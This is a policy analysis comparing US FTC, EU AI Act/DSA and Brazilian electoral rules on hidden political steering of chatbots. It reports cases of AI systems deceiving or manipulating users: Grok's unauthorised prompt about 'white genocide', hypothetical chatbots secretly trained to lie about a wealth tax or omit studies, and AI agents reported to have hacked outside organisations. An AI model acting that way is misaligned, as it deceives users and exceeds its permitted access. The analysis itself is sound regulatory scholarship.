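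A final policy statement would not bind companies by itself. The law firm BCLP says such statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company, and Sayyed points out that judges would interpret Section 5 for themselves. But a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit may well change its chatbot in response to a draft.

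### What the draft covers

The FTC begins its argument with advertising. It quotes OpenAI on making its systems "more useful and reliable", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC infers from such phrases, and from the basic purpose of the products, that companies have told customers their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. It concludes that customers expect accuracy unless the company clearly tells them otherwise. The draft's main evidence about customers themselves is a claim that over 90% of the time they accept AI answers without further checking.

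According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the draft, steering means deliberately directing a system toward goals other than those its users ask for or expect. In the FTC's main example, a developer secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The definition applies whatever the company's motive, which might also be to escape public anger over inflammatory answers, promote its employees' politics, or obey a state law.

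The FTC's draft does not cover honest mistakes. Footnote 46 distinguishes steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits. The FTC also accepts that systems often pursue several goals at once, and that customers will expect many of those goals. Footnote 40 exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

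A company can steer as much as it likes if it discloses the steering prominently enough. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), a line in the terms of service isn't enough, nor is a notice that appears once and is afterward found only in the fine print. The further the chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Steptoe observes that the FTC gives little guidance on what is adequate in practice.

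The FTC concedes in footnote 37 that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". It is certain only that a company crosses the line when it forces a system to put a single ideological objective above everything else. Hardly any product fits that description. A chatbot that slants its answers on immigration still tries to write good computer code and give safe medical advice, so nearly every realistic case falls where the FTC admits it has no clear line.

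### Why the FTC names Colorado

Colorado's AI law covers systems that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, and has little to do with political conversation. According to PPC Land, xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court then stopped the state from enforcing it. In May the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC contends that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

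The FTC is concerned that a company might distort accurate results to avoid liability for treating groups differently. Suppose a firm sells banks a system that predicts which borrowers will repay. The system approves fewer applicants from one ethnic group, so the firm quietly adjusts the scores to bring the approval rates closer, while still advertising the most accurate predictions available. The FTC would regard the banks as deceived, even if the firm made the change to obey Colorado's law.

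The FTC also says that the federal ban on deception overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a doctrine called implied preemption. That claim could weaken state laws on hiring and lending, and a rule against secret political steering would not depend on it.

### A hidden payment and a hidden training aim

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy for a family of five. It recommends one whose manufacturer pays the chatbot's developer $30 for every sale, and nobody tells the user about the payment. Chatbots can probably sway shoppers this way. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found that conversational AI could significantly shift shoppers' preferences.

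Another user asks whether immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers. The developer has trained this chatbot to make people more favourable to immigration and has told nobody. Of the eight good studies, three find that wages fall for workers who left school early, but the chatbot describes only the other five.

| Part of the test | Washing machine | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, omission or practice | The developer hides a payment | The developer hides a training aim |
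| Likely to mislead | Yes, since people assume that unlabelled advice is not advertising | Depends on what the developer promised and what users expect |
| Material | Yes, because it affects a purchase | Probably, if users who knew would have chosen another chatbot |
| Evidence an official needs | The contract with the manufacturer | Training records, and possibly a view of the eight studies |

The FTC has long treated unlabelled paid results in search engines as potentially deceptive. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) oppose the draft on behalf of a technology-policy think tank in *Comments of TechFreedom*, but even they accept that the same reasoning covers a chatbot's paid recommendation. The official needn't know anything about washing machines to apply it, because the developer has hidden the payment even if the recommended machine is the best on the market.

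The immigration case would be just as simple if the developer had promised, "We never train our chatbot to favour a political position." The training records would prove the promise false, regardless of how immigration affects wages.

Without that promise, the FTC has to rely on the general expectation of accuracy, so it must show that the training made the answers less accurate. The developer could reply that its model had picked up exaggerated fears about immigration from the web and that the training corrected them. To decide who was right, an official would have to judge the eight studies and how much attention each deserved. An administration that wanted either less or more immigration would have an interest in the result.

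### Grok's unauthorised instruction

The strongest real example in favour of a rule comes from xAI. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white farmers are being systematically exterminated, in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's earnings. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, have staff review future changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

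An investigator could have established all the relevant facts from xAI's records without ruling on South African politics. The instruction existed, it was political, users didn't know about it, and it had nothing to do with what they had asked.

People noticed the instruction only because it made Grok raise a claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations. If it had told Grok to raise the claim only with users who asked about the country, it might have lasted for months. Users can't be expected to detect a narrower instruction like that, which is a good reason to let an agency see system prompts.

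The case is a weaker reason to punish xAI. The company said somebody had broken its rules, and it admitted the change and removed it quickly. The FTC mentions steering that serves employees' political agendas, but its theory is mainly about companies that choose to deceive. A penalty would make more sense for a company that discovered such an instruction and kept quiet.

The FTC's own evidence of secret steering is weaker than this. Sayyed notes that the agency's main factual support is one news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee, and argues that because the FTC demands evidence from advertisers, it should meet a similar standard itself.

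### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Two months after the Grok incident, a case in Missouri showed how an official could use consumer law against a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots, when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, had put Donald Trump last. Bailey called the answers misleading, warned that the companies might be violating the state's consumer-protection law, and demanded internal records about how their chatbots produced such answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

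Bailey's evidence of deception was that chatbots ranked Trump last. He did not identify a secret instruction or a broken promise about how a company trained its model. But there is no single correct ranking to compare the answers with. Trump may come first if presidents are judged mainly on their support for Israel, and last if they are judged mainly on how they speak of extremists at home. A careful chatbot would have explained this before ranking anyone, if it ranked them at all. Leaving out that explanation makes an answer poor, but it falls far short of consumer fraud.

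Bailey's demand could influence the companies even if it never reaches a court. Answering it takes lawyers and time, and the easiest way to avoid another is to stop the chatbot from comparing presidents. A Democratic attorney general could send the same letter about a chatbot that ranked a Democrat last.

Proof of hidden steering is usually inside the company, so an agency needs the power to demand records. But if officials may use that power whenever they dislike an answer, the demand itself becomes a punishment for the answer. To guard against this, the law could require some sign of concealment first, such as a leaked prompt or an employee's complaint, or the agency could question every large company at once. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its authority to order reports from a whole industry, which could show what companies promise, what customers expect and whether secret steering happens.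 The FTC used this authority in September 2025 to question seven chatbot companies about child safety.

### Selling a product and publishing an opinion

Some commenters shared the FTC's starting point. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer-protection issue, but thought the proposal had overlooked something significant. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed that state laws raise free-speech problems but urged the FTC to show restraint with its own powers. Sayyed supported applying Section 5 to AI, disregarding the company's motive, and rejecting fine print as disclosure, but objected to much of the rest of the proposal.

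Szóka and colleagues object that the FTC regulates business practices and has never policed ordinary speech for objectivity. In 2004 the liberal group MoveOn.org asked the agency to investigate whether Fox News was deceiving viewers with the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, refused, saying the agency could not do so "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". In 2020 another Republican chairman, Joe Simons, resisted pressure from Republicans to act against social media companies for censorship, saying the FTC's authority did not extend to "political content curation".

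*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), written by three digital-rights groups, presents a hypothetical in which the same policy applies to newspapers. Few people would call it consumer protection if an agency announced that newspapers had promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer.

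The FTC replies that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and that its case rests on how companies market them. That is a fair answer to a claim that publishers are immune from consumer law, but Szóka and colleagues argue instead that the FTC can't enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. The draft has no good answer to this objection, and the focus on marketing doesn't resolve it, because Fox's slogan was also marketing.

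A case against Agora Financial, which sold a book on diabetes, shows the limits of the Fox precedent. The court would not assess the book's medical theories, but it found that two advertising claims could be challenged. One was that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", when part of the book was about diet. The other was that science had proved the method, when nobody had tested it. A judge could check both claims without becoming an expert on diabetes. "Our chatbot has no instructions about any candidate" can be checked in the same way, while "our chatbot is fair" is much more like the Fox slogan.

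The agency also faces a political risk. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls.

### Slogans and expectations

Much of the advertising the FTC quotes may be too vague to enforce. Szóka and colleagues say that nobody can measure whether Grok is "truth-seeking". They compare such phrases with YouTube's statement that "everyone deserves to have a voice", which a federal appeals court treated as puffery when PragerU, a conservative media company, sued over how YouTube handled its videos. Encyclopedias have promised much more than chatbots do. The 1922 Encyclopedia Americana, for example, offered "scholarly impartiality" without any political or religious bias.

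The FTC argues that users' expectations also come from the product's purpose. People use a chatbot to solve problems and get information, so they assume it is meant to help them, whatever its slogan. This argument is plausible and may be the best part of the draft. If only precise promises counted, a company could secretly steer its users as long as its advertising stayed vague.

But the FTC offers poor evidence of what people expect. Szóka and colleagues trace the 90% figure to an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. People may skip checking because they are busy or the answer doesn't matter much. They may also check elsewhere, which a study of their conversations would miss. Even complete trust in an answer would not show what users believe about the model's training.

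Other evidence makes it less certain that consumers expect neutrality. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left. Someone who already expects a slant may be less surprised to learn of one, but can still be shocked if they expected it to come from the training text and learn that a company added more on purpose.

Sayyed also notes, in the companies' favour, that the FTC has traditionally been slower to act on cheap, frequently used products that customers can easily judge for themselves, because dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. Anyone can check a chatbot's answer by putting the same question to another chatbot. This works for catching a wrong date, but works poorly for detecting steering that appears only in certain conversations or affects only which facts a chatbot leaves out.

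### Accurate compared with what?

A regulator can't order a company to restore a chatbot's original, neutral version, because no such version ever existed. Post-training always involves choosing which answers to reward, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain. The draft's title, which refers to the "suppression of accuracy", implies that a model is accurate until somebody interferes with it. The law firm ZwillGen rejects this idea in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

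As the groups acknowledge, particular statements can still be true or false. If a developer trains its model to give the wrong unemployment rate, the official figures are a good baseline. The objection is much stronger for advice, moral questions and summaries of mixed evidence, where Sayyed would have the FTC leave the quality and viewpoint of answers alone.

The FTC's exclusion of hallucinations helps a little, because companies need not fear a penalty for every error. But it provides no baseline for judging the answers that companies shape deliberately, and companies deliberately shape every answer to some degree.

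The draft's examples are also politically one-sided. They concern "equity", historical injustices and left-wing ideology, while its exemptions cover refusals to produce unprotected speech and cybersecurity limits. Sayyed thinks the selection is unprincipled. A user whose request meets an undisclosed safety refusal has also failed to get what she asked for, and the politics of a hidden aim are irrelevant under the 1983 test. The FTC's answer on refusals is that reasonable customers would not expect a chatbot to produce unprotected speech. That may be right, but the FTC has no survey showing that customers expect these refusals but do not expect a company to avoid, say, racial stereotypes.

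A later FTC could choose different examples. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that the agency might declare that a model suppresses accuracy on climate science, vaccine safety or American history. The company would then have to change its model or carry a disclaimer the agency found adequate. A company that believed its answers were accurate and kept them would have to tell its customers they were not, which raises a separate free-speech problem about compelled disclosure.

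### State laws against discrimination

Civil-rights and consumer groups object most to the draft's potential effect on laws like Colorado's. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw it, and the federation accused the agency of serving a political agenda. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that rejecting a job applicant because of race is conduct, even when software does it. On this view, a law against such decisions, like a law against outdoor fires, does not force a company to produce "false results."

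The ACLU also disputes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm recommended more men than women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a difference unrelated to their qualifications. Correcting for it would improve the recommendations. The National Consumer Law Center makes the same case on behalf of low-income consumers in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

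Both sides could be right about different systems. The LinkedIn algorithm was measuring the wrong thing, so fixing it did not make it less accurate. But a lending system might predict repayment well for every group, and changing its scores to equalise approvals could make some predictions worse. A bank that paid for those predictions would have reason to want to know about the change. The FTC treats the second situation as typical without showing that it is.

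The FTC says that Congress provided no "state-law safe harbors", so complying with state law does not excuse a company for misleading customers. Sayyed agrees, but says this is far from enough to override the state's law. The lending firm could adjust its scores as Colorado requires and tell the banks that it has done so. The FTC itself says that clear disclosure prevents deception, so the firm can obey both governments.

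### A narrower version

Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to claims an official can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, used the sources the company named or avoided data the company promised not to use. The same rule would apply to hidden aims of any political leaning. The FTC would also have to show how each company's customers understood its advertising.

This version would give an official much less room to punish an unwelcome answer, and Bailey's complaint about the presidential ranking would fail immediately. But a complaint about the Grok incident might fail too, because the obvious claim to hold xAI to in May 2025 was that Grok sought the truth, which a court could well regard as puffery. OpenAI's promise not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT is easier to test, because an investigator can read the messages. Companies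 that make precise promises would therefore face the greatest legal risk, and their lawyers might advise them to promise less.

The FTC could reduce this problem by relying on a narrower implied claim than accuracy. It could argue that a company offering a general-purpose chatbot implies that it has not secretly instructed or trained the chatbot to promote a political position. To prove a violation, the FTC would need the company's records, but it would not have to judge claims about immigration or presidents. It would also need a survey showing that users understand the product this way, and its draft cites none.

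## The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, bans some forms of manipulation, regardless of what a company has told its customers. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. Violations carry the Act's highest fines. The article does not mention politics, but its wording is general enough that an official could try to apply it to an AI system's political answer.

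An AI system breaks the ban only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

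The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition of the ban in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published in February 2025. It wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

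The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. Critics found it unclear and too narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to a final text that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended effects. Financial harm now counts too. The broader wording leaves companies with hidden aims fewer ways to escape the ban, but it also gives officials more terms to interpret.

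### A referendum on a wealth tax

Suppose a member state is about to vote on a yearly 1% tax on wealth above €2 million. The tax would raise about €3 billion a year for hospitals, though economists expect some rich people to move abroad. A retired teacher with €60,000 in savings is inclined to vote yes and asks a chatbot about the tax.

In one version, the chatbot gives him these facts correctly, and he votes no because his daughter works for a businessman who has threatened to leave. In the other version, the chatbot's developer has secretly trained it to defeat the tax. It tells him that the tax starts at €20,000, so he would owe €400 a year, and he votes no for that reason.

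### The technique

*Subliminal techniques* influence people below the level of awareness, for example with an image shown too briefly to notice. A written answer can hardly do this, but the Commission's examples include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. An official could describe almost any choice of emphasis that way, including the accurate chatbot's remark about rich people leaving. The other examples, such as masked sounds and hidden images, suggest that the Commission meant something much narrower.

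*Purposefully manipulative techniques* are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's free choice. They typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, says that a system can learn such techniques from its training text. The company has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and it took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is wider than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

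*Deceptive techniques* present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people or has that effect. The €20,000 threshold is a clear example. A hallucination may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users about the system's limits and added safeguards. But the Commission also requires that the system be neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts, which include elections. People use general chatbots during elections whether or not the developer wants them to. A cautious company might therefore have its chatbot refuse questions about the referendum, although the ban does not require this.

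The Commission also draws on EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. This rule is sensible when a seller prints the price in large type and the fees in small type. Applied to political persuasion, it would let an official challenge an AI system's answer while conceding that every sentence in it was true.

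### The decision

The technique must substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, which the Commission describes as one based on an understanding of the options and their risks and benefits. Officials normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can consider the effect on particular people if the system tailors its messages to them. The accurate chatbot made the teacher better able to decide, even though it changed his mind, while the deceptive one left him with a false belief about the fact that mattered most to him.

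The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a technique leads to a decision, such as a vote. Changing someone's opinion is not enough. The Commission's guidelines blur this requirement by including "opinion- and belief-formation" among the things a technique can impair, but guidelines cannot remove a condition from the law.

An authority needs a plausible link between the technique and the distortion, and evidence that the effect is likely. It does not have to prove that the chatbot changed any votes, which avoids much of the difficulty Velez and colleagues had in detecting the effects of hidden steering. The authority could cite the persuasion experiments described earlier, but it would have to link the effect to the deception rather than to the chatbot's sound arguments, and those experiments suggest that false claims add little to persuasion.

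### The harm

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Its examples are a chatbot that encourages suicide, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, and a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Officials decide whether harm is significant by considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are.

The deceived teacher has suffered none of these harms. He would never have owed the tax, so voting against it costs him nothing directly. An official could argue that the lie harmed other people, since hospitals will not get the €3 billion and patients may suffer. But, as with the steel tariff, whether defeating the tax was a harm depends on whether the tax was a good idea.

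An official might instead argue that the lie harmed democracy. The Commission says that "broader societal harms" may compound individual harms, refers in a footnote to the Act's aim of protecting democracy, and tells authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. But it also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. The most natural reading is that damage to democracy can aggravate harm to individuals but cannot substitute for it.

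If so, the ban probably does not cover the developer's lie about the tax. It might not even cover a chatbot that told one side's supporters the wrong polling day, since losing a vote is not an injury to health or finances. The Commission describes the harms it lists as the "main" types, so a court could add others. As things stand, the harm condition is the best protection that accurate political answers have under Article 5(1)(a), but it also protects serious election lies. The ban would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that manipulated users into attacking members of a minority.

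The harm condition also encourages officials to judge whether a goal is good. The Commission says the ban would not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. A government that regarded support for a radical party as harmful could use the same reasoning to excuse a chatbot that secretly steered people away from that party.

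### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent and respectful of a person's autonomy. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but should provide relevant and accurate information and explain the AI system's purpose. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Most honest political answers fit this description, though parts of it apply better to shops than to politics. The Commission says persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, as when a store helps a customer find the right shoes. But a campaign wants the teacher's vote whether or not its policy is good for him. Political opponents also disagree about which information is "relevant", as in the steel-tariff example. An answer that doesn't meet the Commission's ideal is still lawful unless it meets every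 condition of the ban.

Suppose the finance minister loses the referendum and wants to punish the accurate chatbot. An official could argue that its remark about emigration was misdirection, that the remark's effect was enough to break the ban without any intent, and that the hospitals' lost money was harm to patients. Each step has some support in the guidelines. A court would probably reject the argument, because the chatbot helped the teacher make an informed decision and the Commission favours a narrow reading, but the company would still have to pay to defend itself.

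### Election tools and powerful models

The AI Act also has a high-risk category for systems that are legal but subject to strict duties. Annex III, point 8(b), puts in this category any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for organising a campaign's volunteers. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards.

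This covers a campaign's canvassing chatbot much more clearly than a general-purpose one. A system's intended purpose is what its supplier states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer that openly sells a tool for winning votes will have extra duties, but one that secretly trains its general chatbot to turn users against a tax can say the chatbot is for answering questions. The Commission itself notes that companies seldom document an aim to manipulate.

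Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks they must always assess, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

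The code's definition is broader than the ban's, because it covers beliefs and doesn't require a harmful decision. It is also less of a threat to any single answer, because developers assess what a model could do and officials don't rule on what it told the teacher. But a developer may be tempted to lower a model's measured persuasiveness by having it provide fewer facts. Testing whether a model will deceive people or pursue a hidden aim would avoid that problem.

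### Platforms and political advertising

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It targets designs such as misleading buttons and hard-to-find cancellation pages, so an official can apply it without judging anybody's politics. The Commission also considers such designs manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm.

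Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce certain risks, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The duties begin after the Commission designates a service. They already apply to X, which has Grok built in. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, which is above the threshold.

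These articles give officials far more discretion than Article 5(1)(a) does. The risk to civic discourse may come from lawful speech, and nobody has to show a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or harm to a particular person. But the duty concerns the platform's systems as a whole, and the platform must consider how its measures affect freedom of expression.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires labels on political advertisements and allows online targeting based on personal data only with the person's explicit consent. Advertisers may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as political opinions. If a party paid to appear in a chatbot's answers, these rules would probably apply, and an official could enforce them by looking at the payment and the data used for targeting.

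### Dates, fines and enforcers

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of the manipulation ban. The AI Act dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

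| Rule | In force | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Since 2 February 2025, with penalties since 2 August 2025 | AI Office for companies' chatbots built on their own models, and for AI in the largest platforms; national authorities for most others | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk election systems | From 2 December 2027 | Same division | €15 million or 3% |
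| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| DSA duties of the largest platforms | Since 2023 for the first designated services | Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies to large companies. The high-risk rules will take effect too late for the French presidential election in spring 2027. Even after December 2027, a campaign tool already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly.

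Under the amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the Commission's AI Office supervises companies such as OpenAI and Google when they offer chatbots built on their own models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to an AI system, so they could find a secret instruction telling a chatbot to help defeat a tax. A company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, but the court may also increase it.

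This arrangement makes it harder for a national government to punish ChatGPT for an unwelcome answer. The government's regulator can ask the AI Office to act, but it must give reasons, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The risk is that one body now holds all this power, and its political leaders are commissioners nominated by national governments.

Smaller publishers have less protection from their own governments. If an opposition newspaper builds a chatbot on another company's model, the national authority supervises the chatbot. When a case has effects in other countries, the authority must inform the Commission, which can decide whether the system is prohibited. A purely domestic case has no such automatic check, so the newspaper would depend mainly on its country's courts.

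The EU does not appear to have announced any penalty under the manipulation ban. The AI Office's first known enforcement steps concern security. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). The Office can also evaluate powerful models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so companies have reason to take its views seriously long before any fine.

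The Commission has used the DSA more. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote. A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. Officials could decide the badge issue by comparing what the badge implied with what X did, without judging any political posts.

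### The charge of censorship

US officials have attacked these rules, mainly the DSA, as censorship. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that protecting children from predators online was different from stopping adults from seeing an opinion that a government considers misinformation. That July, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, which accused the EU of using the DSA to make platforms suppress political speech, even outside Europe. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

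Some free-speech groups, including ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation, similarly argue that vague duties and large fines push platforms to remove lawful opinions. The House committee's most specific evidence came from a Commission workshop in May 2025. One exercise involved an anti-Muslim post whose author commented, "we need to take back our country". The committee said the materials treated this phrase as illegal hate speech. The example is troubling because the phrase is common in ordinary politics, though a workshop exercise is not a legal decision.

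The Commission calls the charge unfounded. It says that freedom of expression is central to the DSA, that the law does not require platforms to remove lawful content, and that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative under their own terms. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a platform may write strict terms to avoid trouble with a regulator.

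The DSA does not order platforms to delete lawful posts, as the Commission says, but it does require them to reduce risks to civic discourse, which lawful speech can create. When the speech comes from a platform's own chatbot, the obvious way to reduce those risks is to change the chatbot's answers. Under the 2026 amendments, officials examining AI built into one of the largest platforms are to start with the platform's DSA risk assessment. The DSA also does not require proof that anyone was deceived or harmed, so an official who disliked Grok's accurate answers about a wealth tax would have more success questioning X's assessment than alleging manipulation under Article 5(1)(a).

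## Brazil's ban on chatbot opinions about candidates

In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted a rule that bars AI companies from letting their chatbots give opinions about candidates or recommend a vote, even if the answer is accurate and the user asked for it. The EU's ban requires officials to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm, but Brazil's rule requires none of these. The rule covered the October 2026 general election, in which Brazilians voted for a president, Congress and state governors.

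### What the court banned

The ban is in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amended the court's standing rules on election advertising. It forbids companies that offer AI systems to do any of the following, "even if requested by the user":

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances
- express opinions, indicate an electoral preference or recommend a vote
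- favour or disfavour anyone in the election in any other way, directly or indirectly, including through automated replies

Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban was meant to prevent algorithmic interference in how voters make up their minds. Cármen Lúcia, then the court's president, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Nunes Marques later said that democracy cannot tolerate manipulation of the voter's will, according to a June TSE bulletin (2026).

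The resolution bans a subject, so it does not define manipulation. An official enforcing it does not need to know why a company trained its chatbot a certain way, whether the user noticed the influence, or whether the user's vote changed. A reply that tells the user to vote for a particular candidate breaks the rule, whoever the candidate is. The rule's main appeal is that it leaves the official very little discretion in such cases.

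The last item on the list gives officials much more power, because almost any informative answer about a candidate indirectly helps or hurts someone. The clause has no exception for accurate answers, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its chatbot was right, as it could if it were accused of deception.

### Who enforces it, and how

In Brazil, judges organise elections and settle disputes about them. The TSE has seven members: three Supreme Court justices, two judges from another high court, and two lawyers whom the president appoints from Supreme Court lists. Members serve for at most four years, according to Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*. The court adopted the ban unanimously. Lula, the current president, nominated Cármen Lúcia to the Supreme Court, and his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, nominated Nunes Marques, so it is hard to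 argue that the rule was designed to help one side.

But the court's members do not choose most of the cases, because any party, coalition or candidate can file a complaint under Brazil's elections law. The people most likely to complain about an answer are those it hurts, and the word "disfavour" gives them a legal argument even if the answer is true. A well-funded campaign can file more complaints than a small one, so enforcement could be lopsided even if every judge is fair.

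The ban sets no penalty. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but that the amount is not fixed in advance and a company could challenge it. Another lawyer, Fernando Neisser, told Courthouse News that a resolution cannot create a new penalty or unlawful act. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor, called the court's regulation of AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory", since Congress has passed no law on the subject.

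In July, the TSE (2026) ordered companies with over five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by 16 August. The plan had to describe the technical safeguards that stop a chatbot from favouring candidates or recommending votes, and how the company tests them. The court can ask for changes or order an audit. If a company files nothing, the court publishes its name, demands the information directly, and bars it from carrying paid political content until it has an approved plan. That last measure would not affect a chatbot company that sells no political advertising.

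Eleven platforms filed documents, and their plans included ways to avoid recommending how to vote (Mendes, 2026, *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*). The companies' final reports on how they carried out their plans are due on 19 December 2026.

### Three questions for a chatbot

Suppose two candidates for president, Prado and Moura, have published budget plans. Independent economists estimate that Prado's plan would add 30 billion reais a year to the deficit and Moura's 80 billion. Moura has also said that voting machines switched votes in the last election, which every audit contradicts.

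If a voter asks "Who should I vote for?", the rule clearly forbids the chatbot to name anyone. The chatbot can still suggest how to choose, for example by comparing the candidates' records and proposals. A voter who wanted to be told what to do loses little of value. But some voters already know what they want and need help finding the candidate who offers it. AFP found an X user who had listed six criteria and asked Grok which candidate best met them. Answering that is closer to looking something up than to giving an opinion, but the ban still covers it because the answer is a recommendation.

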